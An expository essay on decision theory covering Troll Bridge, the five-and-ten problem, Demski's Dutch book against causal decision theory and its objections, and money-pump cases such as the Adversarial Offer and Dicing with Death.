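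In the five-and-ten problem, winning means getting the $10. At every stage of the sequence, the probability of winning is 1 given that the agent takes the $10 and 0 given that it takes the $5. Taking the $10 is therefore correct at every stage and in the limit. Taylor proved that a COEDT agent takes the $10 with probability 1, and that suitable oracles exist in general. She compared her method to trembling-hand perfection in game theory, which keeps only equilibria that survive when players make very rare mistakes.

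COEDT gives every action a conditional expectation without requiring the agent to explore. Unlike Popper's axioms, it also ties that expectation to what happens when nearly identical agents take the action. But Taylor found, when considering a sequence of choices, that the result can depend on how these agents' rare mistakes are correlated.

In Taylor's example, one agent chooses between ending the game with a payoff of 0 and passing control to a second agent, which chooses between payoffs of ½ and 1. Both want the payoff to be high. In one equilibrium, the first agent passes control and the second always chooses ½, because in the sequence leading to the limit, the first is more likely to end the game when the second would choose 1. The first agent never ends the game in the limit, yet the possibility still deters the second from choosing 1. Taylor called this a serious problem for sequential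 decisions and for games between players with the same goal.

### The scary door

COEDT shows that an agent does not always need to experiment. Demski contrasted the five-and-ten problem with one in which reasoning cannot replace experience. In the second problem, an agent believes that doors of a certain shade of red may hide monsters that would destroy the universe if disturbed. It cannot find out beforehand whether this is true. If the doors are safe, opening one would sometimes be useful.

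An agent that opens each door with probability 1 in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of opening at least one in its first 1,000 encounters. If there are no monsters, it learns something useful, but if there are, it destroys the universe. An agent that never opens the doors avoids the danger but may never learn that they are safe.

No definition of conditional probability removes this trade-off. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent already has the information it needs, and a good theory should let it use that information. In the scary door problem, what the agent expects depends on its initial beliefs. A rule that forced agents to correct such beliefs by experiment would also force them to take disastrous risks.

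### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads an agent to choose badly. *Troll Bridge*, Demski's account of Eisenstat's results, describes a troll that blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it "for a dumb reason". The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge explodes while it is crossing, and 0 for staying off the bridge.

In the EDT version, the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. The agent crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and stays off if its probability of staying off is 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays off if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0.

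It seems that the agent could simply cross because crossing looks worthwhile, and the troll would leave it alone. But let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that B is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Because B is provable, the agent is certain of it. Its conditional expectation for crossing is therefore −10, if it is defined at all.
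3. Staying off is worth 0, so the agent cannot have crossed because crossing looked better.
4. It must have crossed because its probability of crossing was zero.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent doesn't cross because it becomes certain that crossing would be disastrous, not because it weighs a small risk against a large reward. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, however confident it was that its logic was consistent.

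In Eisenstat's original version, the agent relies only on proofs, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. That agent's refusal to cross is more defensible because it cannot prove that its logic is consistent and has no way to weigh the risk. Even so, Demski thought it should be uncertain what would happen if it crossed, rather than certain that the bridge would explode.

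One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, since an agent whose logic proved its own consistency would be inconsistent. Demski replied by analogy that a chess player should work out the consequences of a move before deciding that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

Another objection is that a real agent can find only a limited number of proofs, whereas Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so a limit on proof length does not by itself block arguments of this type. Demski held that the agent only needs to trust the proofs it finds and eventually find the relevant one.

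Random exploration does not help if the troll also counts it as a dumb reason to cross. According to Demski, an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. He left out his proof of this result. A simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning can avoid the problem. If it starts out believing that crossing is good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

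Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, an internal fault would make the agent more likely to take an action and would also cause harm, so an EDT agent avoids the action because it is evidence of the fault. In Troll Bridge, however, the fault is in the agent's own logic, and the agent cannot check for it the way it could notice an urge to smoke. The Troll Bridge proof depends on the chicken rule, which protects the agent from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

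### Equal values, separate calculations

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, recalls that he resisted the argument for a long time because he did not know which logical counterfactuals were correct. He later realised that Eisenstat did not need a single correct set. In probability theory, people can start with different coherent beliefs, and a theory of counterfactuals could allow different counterfactuals in the same way. One basic requirement would be that if the agent takes an action, the consequences it expected must match what happens.

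A CDT agent of this kind can cross the bridge. Suppose its causal and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off. If B were provable, the conditional expectation of crossing would have to fall to −10. But the causal expectation is a separate quantity, so it could remain at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked worthwhile, so the troll would do nothing and the agent would get 10.

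Step 3 of the argument therefore fails. Without it, the agent cannot show that B would be true if it were provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the conditional expectation can stay at 10. The two expectations agree in the situation the agent actually faces and differ only in the hypothetical case where B is provable.

This is why Demski prefers CDT, with expectations that match the conditional ones, to EDT. An EDT agent has no separate expectation to rely on when it considers what would follow if B were provable. CDT also doesn't need the chicken rule, since its expectations are defined for actions of probability zero. The example supports the claim that the two theories should assign equal values, but it also shows that an agent's choice may depend on how it calculates them.

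The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses while its causal and conditional expectations differ. Demski answers that such a troll would punish anyone who decided differently from EDT. Since EDT agents do not cross either, nobody could cross safely and there would be no mistake to explain. This reply is reasonable if Troll Bridge is meant to test whether an agent misses an available opportunity, but it makes the case for CDT depend on which trolls one considers fair.

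A larger gap is that Demski stipulated that the agent's causal and conditional expectations match, and a full theory would have to explain why they do. If the theory required causal expectations to follow every proof about an action's consequences, the agent would again refuse to cross, but if it required too little, those expectations could permanently fail to match the conditional ones. Demski wanted constraints that would bring the two together as the agent learned, but he had not yet constructed them. He offered a betting argument as a reason for them to match, but it applies only to actions with positive probability.

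## Can an agent lose money because its causal and conditional expectations differ?

Demski's betting argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. If an agent's causal and conditional expectations for some action differ, a bookmaker can sell it a bet before it decides and buy the bet back for less while it is deciding. Demski concluded that the two expectations should be equal for every action available to the agent. He published the argument in 2019 and replaced it with a more general version in 2020.

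### What a Dutch book shows

Dutch books are a standard way to defend the laws of probability. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

The loss is hypothetical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, the agent can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the other side of the same bets would give it a sure gain. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who introduced the argument, regarded probabilities that allow a sure loss as a kind of inconsistency. On this reading, the loss only shows that the probabilities are inconsistent, so its size does not matter.

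A bookmaker can also place the bets at different times. David Lewis used such a sequence to argue that people should update their beliefs by conditioning on what they learn. His bookmaker exploits the difference between an agent's current probability for A given E and its probability for A after learning E. The sequence works only against an agent committed in advance to a particular way of departing from the rule. Demski's argument meets a similar requirement, because a CDT agent is committed in advance to using causal expectations when it decides.

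### Buying for 2d and selling for d

The bookmaker picks an action a for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ. Just before the decision, it offers the agent a bet B at a price of 2d. If the agent does a, B pays

(cdt(a) − U) · s

where s is +1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a) and −1 if it is smaller. If the agent does anything else, B pays nothing. U is the utility from the original problem, without the bets. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for d.

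For example, suppose a predictor has put 11 in a box if it expected the agent to leave the box shut, and 1 if it expected the agent to open it. Leaving the box shut is worth 9. The agent gives a probability of 0.2 to opening the box and 0.2 to the predictor having expected this, but 0.7 to the predictor having expected it if the agent does open the box. Then:

cdt(open) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9

edt(open) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4

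The bet therefore pays 9 − U if the agent opens the box. The agent receives 8 if it finds 1 inside and must pay 2 if it finds 11. Before the decision, the bet is worth

0.2 × (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2) = 0.2 × 5 = 1

With d = 0.4 the price is 0.8, so the agent buys the bet. This is the right choice under CDT because buying the bet does not influence whether the agent later opens the box. When deciding whether to buy, the agent therefore treats the opening as an ordinary uncertain event and uses conditional probabilities to calculate the bet's expected payoff.

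During the decision, CDT evaluates opening as an intervention, which leaves the probability that the box holds 1 at 0.2. If the agent opens the box, the bet is then worth 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. If it leaves the box shut, the bet pays nothing. The agent now has four options, with these causal expectations:

| | Keep the bet | Sell the bet for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the box | 9 | 9.4 |
| Leave it shut | 9 | 9.4 |

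Selling is better by 0.4 in both rows. The agent has paid 0.8, gets back 0.4 and no longer holds the bet, so it has lost 0.4 whatever it does and whatever is in the box. The factor of two is only for convenience. The bookmaker could charge almost 1 for the bet and buy it back for almost nothing, and the agent would lose almost 1.

The argument also works if cdt(a) is less than edt(a), because s reverses the bet. With cdt(a) = 4 and edt(a) = 9, the bet pays U − 4 if the agent does a. It is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 beforehand and 4 − 4 = 0 at the decision. Newcomb's problem is an example. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two has a causal expectation of $500,000 for one-boxing and a conditional expectation of $990,000. It should be willing to pay up to $245,000 for the bet beforehand and, if it follows CDT, to sell it for a dollar at the decision.

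Under EDT, an agent that leaves the box shut should sell the bet, but the bet is still worth 5 to an agent that opens the box. Demski thought of the argument as a formal version of Christiano's argument for EDT, but he did not present it as a reason to prefer EDT.

### What was wrong with the 2019 version

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the bets came in the opposite order. The agent made one bet as part of its decision and another immediately afterwards. Demski's example was Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent gives itself a 50% chance of survival whichever city it chooses. When choosing a city, the agent could also pay 1 for a bet that returned 3 if it survived, from which it expected a net gain of 0.5. Once it had acted, it no longer expected to survive, so it accepted 0.5 in exchange for paying 3 if it survived. The two payments of 3 would cancel out if it survived, and neither would be made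 if it died, so the agent lost 0.5 in either case.

This does not generalise, because a bet that forms part of a decision can change the decision. A reader showed this with the agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10 and damage is worth −1,000. The bookmaker can exploit the difference between the agent's causal and conditional expectations for going right only by getting it to go right, perhaps by charging 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right undamaged. But going right is then the better option for an undamaged agent, so it is no longer a sign of damage and the two expectations no longer differ.

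Demski answered by moving one of the bets to before the decision. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, a bet that pays 2 if the agent goes right after a strike is worth about two millionths beforehand. The agent buys it for one millionth and sells it during the decision for a tenth of that price. Demski also asked, in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, what assumptions a general theorem would need. The revised argument keeps the early bet and fixes another weakness of the original, in which the agent already knew what it had done when it made the later bet.

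### An agent that knows what it will do

A CDT agent knows how it evaluates its options, so it should be able to work out which one it will choose. It would then assign that action probability 1 and the others probability 0. A bet on an action with probability 0 is worth nothing to the agent beforehand, so it will not pay for one. For example, an agent that is sure it will two-box pays nothing for a bet on one-boxing, however much its causal and conditional expectations for one-boxing differ.

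Demski accepted that the argument does not apply to actions the agent is sure it will not take. For the action it is sure it will take, the argument requires only that supposing something already certain should change nothing, which a defender of CDT can easily grant. He thought even this was a significant concession. For instance, it rules out the usual account of Death in Damascus, in which an agent chooses a city while still giving itself a 50% chance of survival there.

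He also replied that realistic agents rarely know for certain what they will do. A logical inductor, for instance, is typically unsure which of its expectations is highest.

His other reply depends on what a decision theory is. Researchers at MIRI tend to think of CDT and EDT as procedures that an agent runs. Academic philosophers usually think of them as norms, which state what an agent ought to do even if it doesn't or can't follow them. *Logical Induction* similarly distinguishes its criterion, which a sequence of prices may or may not meet, from the algorithm that meets it. If CDT is a norm, it must also give good advice to agents that do not follow it and are unsure what they will do, so it can be criticized for advising them to lose money.

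Defenders of CDT cannot easily reject this reply, because they already rely on the normative reading. Philosophers ask what each theory would advise in the smoking lesion problem, even though it is hard to see how an agent that consistently followed either theory could be in it. Nate Soares of MIRI argues against judging a theory by situations its followers would never reach, because he thinks the purpose of a decision is to make bad outcomes inconsistent.

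### An agent that explores

Responding to the revised version, Alex Mennen argued that the result depends on where the probabilities of the actions come from. He thought the argument failed if they came from exploration, which is how Demski had usually justified them.

To see why, suppose that leaving the box shut is worth 10 instead of 9. A CDT agent now prefers to leave it shut. Suppose it still opens the box 20% of the time because of a random draw, which the predictor can partly foresee, so that its expectations for opening are the same as before. It buys the bet for 0.8. When it decides, its best option is to leave the box shut and sell the bet, and 80% of the time this is what happens, for a loss of 0.4. The rest of the time, the draw makes it open the box without selling. It then holds a bet worth 5, for which it paid 0.8. On average it gains

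0.2 × 4.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

This is not a Dutch book, since the bet had value only because the agent might open the box, and the agent sells the bet only when it has chosen to leave the box closed.

Mennen considered whether it would help to let the agent choose between selling and keeping the bet even when the draw overrides its choice about the box. He thought the agent would then keep the bet. The causal expectation of 9 applies when the agent opens the box deliberately. An agent that intends to leave the box shut has to consider what to expect if the draw makes it open the box anyway. In that case the predictor has probably foreseen the draw, so the bet is worth 5.

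Mennen argued that the Dutch book also fails when the uncertainty comes from new information. Suppose the agent buys the bet while its causal expectation for opening is 9, then hears news that lowers it to 7. The bet still pays 9 − U, so it is worth 2 to an agent that opens the box, and CDT no longer recommends selling it for 0.4. The bookmaker could instead define the bet in terms of the causal expectation at the moment of decision. But by then, an agent whose only uncertainty was about the news will know what it is going to do. It can foresee that the bet will have value only if it takes an action it considers worse than another, so it will not buy.

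Demski replies, using the distinction between norms and procedures, that the exploring agent "isn't dutch-booked, but CDT recommends a dutch book." The agent does not strictly follow CDT, since CDT never recommends acting at random, but CDT still recommends that it sell the bet whether it opens the box or leaves it shut. An agent that followed this advice in both cases would be sure to lose 0.4. The exploring agent avoids the loss only because the draw prevents it from following the advice.

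This reply requires CDT to give the same advice about opening the box deliberately and opening it by accident. A defender can avoid that by treating the agent's decision as its action and the draw as part of the environment, much as Ahmed did for an agent whose hand might slip. If the agent decides to leave the box shut, CDT then includes the 20% chance that the draw opens it anyway. The bet is therefore still worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and CDT recommends keeping it rather than selling it for 0.4.

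Mennen's objection therefore succeeds against the use of exploration in this argument, but it does not affect agents whose uncertainty comes from indecision. In the original example, where leaving the box shut is worth 9, the agent is undecided as Joyce described. If it were sure to open the box, the predictor would probably have expected this, and leaving the box shut would be better by 5. If it were sure to leave the box shut, opening would be worth 10.25. Its deliberation is stable only when the probability of opening is 0.2, which makes both options worth 9. Selling the bet adds 0.4 to each, so the agent remains undecided about the box but is certain to sell. No random draw interferes and the agent receives no news, so it is certain to lose 0.4 if it buys the bet.

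### Hidden knowledge

A bookmaker who knows more than an agent can always make money from that agent. One who knew every mathematical truth could profit from anyone unsure about a digit of pi, but this would not show that the person was irrational. Christopher Hitchcock has therefore argued that it matters what the bookmaker has to know to profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a diner who ate spaghetti last night and expects to have forgotten it in a year. A bookmaker may be able to exploit this change in the diner's beliefs, but perhaps only by remembering the meal.

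Demski's bookmaker doesn't need a similar advantage, because it can offer the bet without knowing any more than the agent does about what the agent will do. The bookmaker sets the terms so that the causal expectation of the bet is zero if the agent does a, and the bet is void if the agent does something else. To do this, the bookmaker only needs to know cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), which are the agent's own expectations and probability. Demski's reply is convincing as long as the agent can calculate these three numbers itself.

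### Learning between the bets

An agent can reasonably buy a bet and later sell it at a loss if it has learned something in the meantime. Perhaps the agent learns what it is doing when it considers opening the box, and so revises its view of the bet.

Demski replied that the agent observes nothing between the two offers, since considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it. He added that even new information could not justify the trades. An agent may sometimes have reason to sell a bet it bought earlier, but if it knows that it will want to sell no matter what it learns, it should not have bought the bet.

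A simpler reply is that if the agent learned that it was opening the box, its probability that the predictor had expected this would rise to 0.7. The bet would then be worth 5, and the agent would keep it. The agent sells because CDT does not let it treat opening the box as evidence. One could design a CDT agent that updates whenever it notices that it is about to act, but its causal expectation for the chosen action would then match the conditional one. A reader of the 2019 version noticed that such an agent might also keep changing its mind and never act.

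Rachael Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal an inconsistency from those that reveal only self-doubt, as when someone expects a drug to distort their judgement. Demski's case seems closer to inconsistency, because the undecided agent does not expect its judgement to get worse, and it values the same bet at both 1 and 0 from the same beliefs.

### Bets that change what the agent does

Another worry is that the agent might open the box to collect on the bet. The bookmaker would then have to set the price using the probability of opening given that the agent has bought the bet, which might not be 0.2. One reader thought this reduced Demski's result to a limit on how far the two expectations could differ.

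Demski's main answer was to make the bets smaller. If the bookmaker divides every amount by 1,000, the agent pays 0.0008 for the bet, sells it for 0.0004, and has little reason to let the bets affect anything else. If two options are exactly tied, though, even a tiny payment could decide between them. The box example contains an exact tie, but selling the bet is worth the same under both options, so it doesn't break the tie.

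The agent could also have strange counterfactuals, such as a belief that accepting the bet would cause a disaster, and so refuse it. Demski excluded such beliefs by assumption and pointed out that all Dutch books make assumptions of this kind. The bookmaker in the rain example, for instance, assumes that betting on rain does not make rain more likely.

Unlike rain, an agent's own choice is under its control. Some philosophers, following Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that an agent cannot rationally assign probabilities to its options while it is choosing between them. One of their reasons is that the agent's willingness to bet on an option depends on what it would gain by taking that option, not on the odds. Hájek rejects this and the other main arguments for the view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, while Liu and Price defend the view against him.

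Demski saw no reason to treat actions differently. He noted that people bet on elections in which they can vote. He also imagined an imp that sits on the agent's shoulder and predicts its actions without influencing them. The usual Dutch books would apply to the imp's probabilities, and he asked why the agent's should be exempt. A reader answered that the imp never has to make the decision, so it never reaches the point of selling the bet. Demski conceded this and said that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent controls, though he did not know what they would be.

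Even if Spohn and Levi are right, the argument may still hold. The agent needs a probability for opening the box only when it buys the bet, and it could buy the bet before deliberating. When it decides, its causal expectations depend on what the predictor expected and do not require that probability. But an agent that bought the bet first might revise its beliefs as it deliberated, which is again Mennen's case of new information.

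The bookmaker's offer to buy back the bet also splits each action into two, one with the sale and one without. An agent that assigned probabilities by counting its options might therefore change its probability of opening the box. Demski assumed that the probabilities of the two new versions add up to that of the original action, though either can be zero. He defended this on the grounds that the bet is worth nothing to a CDT agent when it makes the decision, so the offer does not favour any action. The assumption is reasonable, especially for small bets.

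### Is this only dynamic inconsistency?

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it wants its later self to choose differently than it will. Philosophers already knew that both CDT and EDT can have this defect. For instance, Schwarz has shown that in one variant of Newcomb's problem, an attractive form of CDT permits an agent to choose a plan but not to carry it out. One could therefore dismiss the Dutch book as another example of dynamic inconsistency.

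Demski replied that EDT is consistent in an important class of problems, those in which payoffs depend only on the actions the agent takes and not on what it would have done in other situations. If the possible sequences of observations and actions are drawn as a branching tree, a later choice in these problems affects only the branches that follow it. When an EDT agent thinks ahead, each later choice contributes the expected utility it will have at the time, multiplied by the probability of reaching it. The agent therefore ranks the options in advance the same way it will rank them later.

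This class leaves out XOR Blackmail and versions of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, but it includes the ordinary Newcomb's problem. There, a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its prediction, but it two-boxes if it has not committed. CDT can look consistent if we ask only whether the agent would want an outside intervention to change its later action. It would not, because the intervention would not change the prediction. Demski thought the agent's willingness to commit was the better test.

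Other work suggests that EDT's advantage is limited. Rothfus's *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice* (2018) uses an example from Skyrms to argue that evidentialists are little better than causalists at keeping their actions consistent with their plans. A 2024 article with the same title finds that, on the assumptions behind the charge of inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem. Inconsistency between plans and actions is therefore weak evidence against CDT in particular. A sure loss is stronger evidence, which is why Demski wrote in 2019 that only CDT "may be Dutch-booked in this way".

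But an agent that thinks ahead could avoid the sure loss by refusing to pay 0.8 for a bet it knows it will sell for 0.4. As in the 2019 version, the bookmaker can prevent this by making the later offer whether or not the agent accepted the earlier one. An agent that did not buy the bet could then, while deciding, take 0.4 in return for owing whatever the bet would have paid. CDT values that debt at 0 and recommends taking the money. Looking ahead, the agent expects the debt to cost it 1, so it expects to lose 0.6 if it does not buy the bet. If it buys, it loses exactly 0.4. CDT therefore recommends buying, even to an agent that thinks ahead.

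Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, defends CDT against a different sequence of bets, devised by Ahmed. He distinguishes the probabilities an agent has when it starts to deliberate from those it has when it finishes. He thinks deliberation should change the initial probabilities that make a loss seem unavoidable, and that if several states of belief are stable, the agent should end up in the best one. The agent then avoids the guaranteed loss in Ahmed's bets. This defence does not help in the box example, because only one state of belief is stable and the agent is already in it when the bookmaker makes its offers. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives further cases in which CDT leads to a loss.

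### Unlikely actions and impossible ones

The bookmaker cannot charge more for the bet than the agent thinks it is worth, which is

P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

The most it can win is therefore proportional to the probability of the action. If the expectations differ by 5, the limit is 1 when the agent opens the box with probability 0.2, 0.1 when the probability is 0.02, and 0.005 when it is 0.001.

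Under the traditional Dutch book standard, any sure loss is a sign of irrationality, however small. The size of the loss matters for agents such as logical inductors, which may lose some money to bets but not an unlimited amount. By that standard, an agent could maintain a large difference between its causal and conditional expectations for longer if the action is very unlikely than if it is likely.

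How long this can last depends on how quickly the action becomes rare. Suppose the agent faces the box every day and the gap stays at 5. If the probability of opening on day n is 1/n, the daily limits are 5, 2.5, 1.67 and so on, and their sum grows without bound. If the probability is 1/n², the sum stays below 8.3. Demski proposed that the two expectations should converge for any efficiently computable sequence of actions whose probabilities stay above some fixed positive number. He suspected the same was true when the probabilities shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite.

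When action a has probability zero, the agent will not pay anything for the bet, and edt(a) is undefined. Demski considered filling in the missing value by a method such as Taylor's conditional oracles and then reversing the trades, so that the bookmaker pays the agent to accept a bet and later charges it to cancel. Suppose the agent is certain that it will leave the box shut, and its causal and conditional expectations for opening it are still 9 and 4. The bookmaker pays it 0.1 to accept a bet that pays 4 − U if it opens the box. This bet is fair according to the conditional expectation, but CDT values it at −5 when the agent considers opening. If cancelling costs 1, CDT therefore rates opening the box and cancelling above opening the box and keeping the bet, even though cancelling would leave the agent 0.9 worse off than making neither trade.

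The agent does neither, however. It leaves the box shut, so the bet is void and the bookmaker loses 0.1. Demski still thought it moderately damning that CDT would prefer being Dutch-booked to taking the same action without being Dutch-booked. The result also depends on requiring the bet to be fair by the filled-in value. An agent that gives opening the box a probability of zero would accept a terrible bet on it just as readily, and might then want to pay to cancel that bet even if its two expectations were equal.

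## Do other money-losing cases against CDT support convergence?

Demski's bookmaker designs a bet around the difference between an agent's causal and conditional expectations. Other philosophers have found simpler trades in which someone makes money from a CDT agent by predicting what it will do. These trades are good evidence against the recommendations of physical CDT, but they constrain an agent's expectations much less than Demski's argument does.

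### The Adversarial Offer

A CDT agent usually leaves Newcomb's problem with less money than an EDT agent, but with no less than it started with. It can also foresee that the opaque box will probably be empty, so it would not pay a high price to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case where a CDT agent pays for a trade it could have refused at no cost.

In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she did not expect the buyer to take. Both of them believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee. The buyer's net gain is as follows:

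| | Seller expected box 1 | Seller expected box 2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities for the three predictions. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing $3. Under CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50. It costs $1, so CDT recommends buying a box, with an expected gain of at least $0.50.

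However, the seller probably predicted which box the buyer would take. The chosen box contains money only 25% of the time, so the expected result of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT uses this figure and recommends buying neither box.

Once a CDT buyer has paid, it also expects to lose $0.25, because its purchase is then evidence about what the seller predicted. This weakens the objection that −$0.25 is a conditional expectation, which CDT rejects as a guide to choice. A buyer who took the offer 1,000 times would lose about $250.

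### Paying to avoid the offer

The second scenario turns this expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

On Monday, CDT evaluates Tuesday's purchase with conditional probabilities, just as it evaluated Demski's bet before the decision. The buyer knows it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so it pays the $0.20. That loss is certain, and the buyer could have avoided it by refusing both offers. An EDT agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss results from the choice CDT recommends on Tuesday.

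Oesterheld and Conitzer have a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed, so the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer does. This is their answer to the objection that the seller profits from hidden knowledge.

They also argue that this is worse than CDT's dynamic inconsistency in Newcomb's problem, where the agent can explain that its preference changes after the prediction because it can no longer influence the box. The agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. A CDT agent could avoid Monday's payment by evaluating whole plans in advance, because refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel one. But planning in advance doesn't help when the seller offers only the boxes, and the agent still loses $0.25 on average.

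### How much does the seller need to know?

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, which weakens the most direct defence of CDT, that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in each box she fills. For example, a seller who is right 51% of the time could use $2.02. According to CDT, at least one box then offers an expected gain of a cent or more, but the buyer actually loses about a cent on average.

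People are at least this predictable in similar games. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly by running it.

The seller must know something about the choice that the buyer does not. If she relied only on a well-known tendency to take the left-hand box, a buyer who knew of it would expect the money to be in the right-hand box and buy that one instead.

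Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a moderately accurate predictor in a real Newcomb's problem could rely on statistical patterns, but a near-perfect one would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. Participants could not then tell whether they were the simulation, which gives CDT a reason to recommend one-boxing. According to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant should value one-boxing $499,500 more than two-boxing.

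The same idea does not protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose a buyer plans to take neither box and thinks it is equally likely to be the real buyer or the seller's perfect simulation. If it is real, both boxes are full and buying one gains $2. If it is the simulation, buying a box only empties one that the real buyer will not take. CDT therefore assigns buying an expected gain of $1 and recommends it over the plan. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* finds that the method works in general only if the agent and its simulations make independent random choices.

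### Deliberating until the boxes are tied

Another defence of CDT starts from Joyce's account of deliberation. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) defends a similar view, in which an agent whose options have become equally good must somehow break the tie.

In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who leans towards box 1 has evidence that box 1 is empty and starts to favour box 2. Its deliberation settles when it is equally likely to buy either. Each box then has a causal expected value of $0.50, compared with $0 for buying neither. Deliberation therefore makes the buyer indifferent between the boxes, but the buyer still prefers buying one to buying neither.

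Whether the buyer loses depends on how it breaks the tie. If the seller cannot foresee this, the buyer finds money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. If she foresees it 75% of the time, the buyer loses $0.25 on average, just as it would have without deliberating. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable does not help. Buying a box is evidence that the other one is full, and buying neither is evidence that both are. If the buyer cannot randomise unpredictably, none of the three options is therefore ratifiable.

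### Tossing a coin

A buyer that picked a box by flipping a coin the seller cannot predict would gain $0.50 on average. But standard CDT does not require the buyer to flip the coin, because the causal expectation of doing so is the average of the two boxes' expectations, which is never higher than the better of them. A buyer that breaks ties by always taking box 1 also follows CDT, and the seller can still predict its choice.

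One could require the agent to randomise when its options are tied. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with a case in which the seller watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees it toss a coin. Tossing a coin and then buying now causes a loss of about $1, so CDT recommends choosing a box without the coin, and the buyer again loses $0.25 on average.

If the seller instead leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, the buyer may expect empty boxes and keep its money. The coin therefore protects the buyer from only some sellers. Armendt thinks randomising may be a good idea in such problems, but he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by giving the agent options it did not originally have.

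### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds to Death in Damascus an unpredictable coin that the agent can use for a small fee, like the offer that Carl declined. Suppose survival is worth 10 and the fee is 0.1. Using the coin is worth 4.9, while under EDT each city is worth almost nothing. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* goes through Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends paying. The causal expectations of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is higher than the coin's 4.9.

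Joyce answers that the agent should deliberate until the cities are tied and then pick one arbitrarily. Gallow finds this hard to accept in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the book that contains Joyce's answer. If the agent had to choose between paying for the coin and leaving its future self to pick a city, CDT would recommend paying, because it treats the future pick as evidence of where Death will be. Gallow sees no good reason for the advice to change when the agent picks immediately after deliberating.

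A better reply is to ask exactly what Death can foresee. Wolfgang Schwarz does this in *Dicing with death*, a response that shares the title of Ahmed's paper. He assumes that an undecided CDT agent ends up in one city or the other by some tie-breaking process. With the numbers above, the average results are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 4.9 |
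| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

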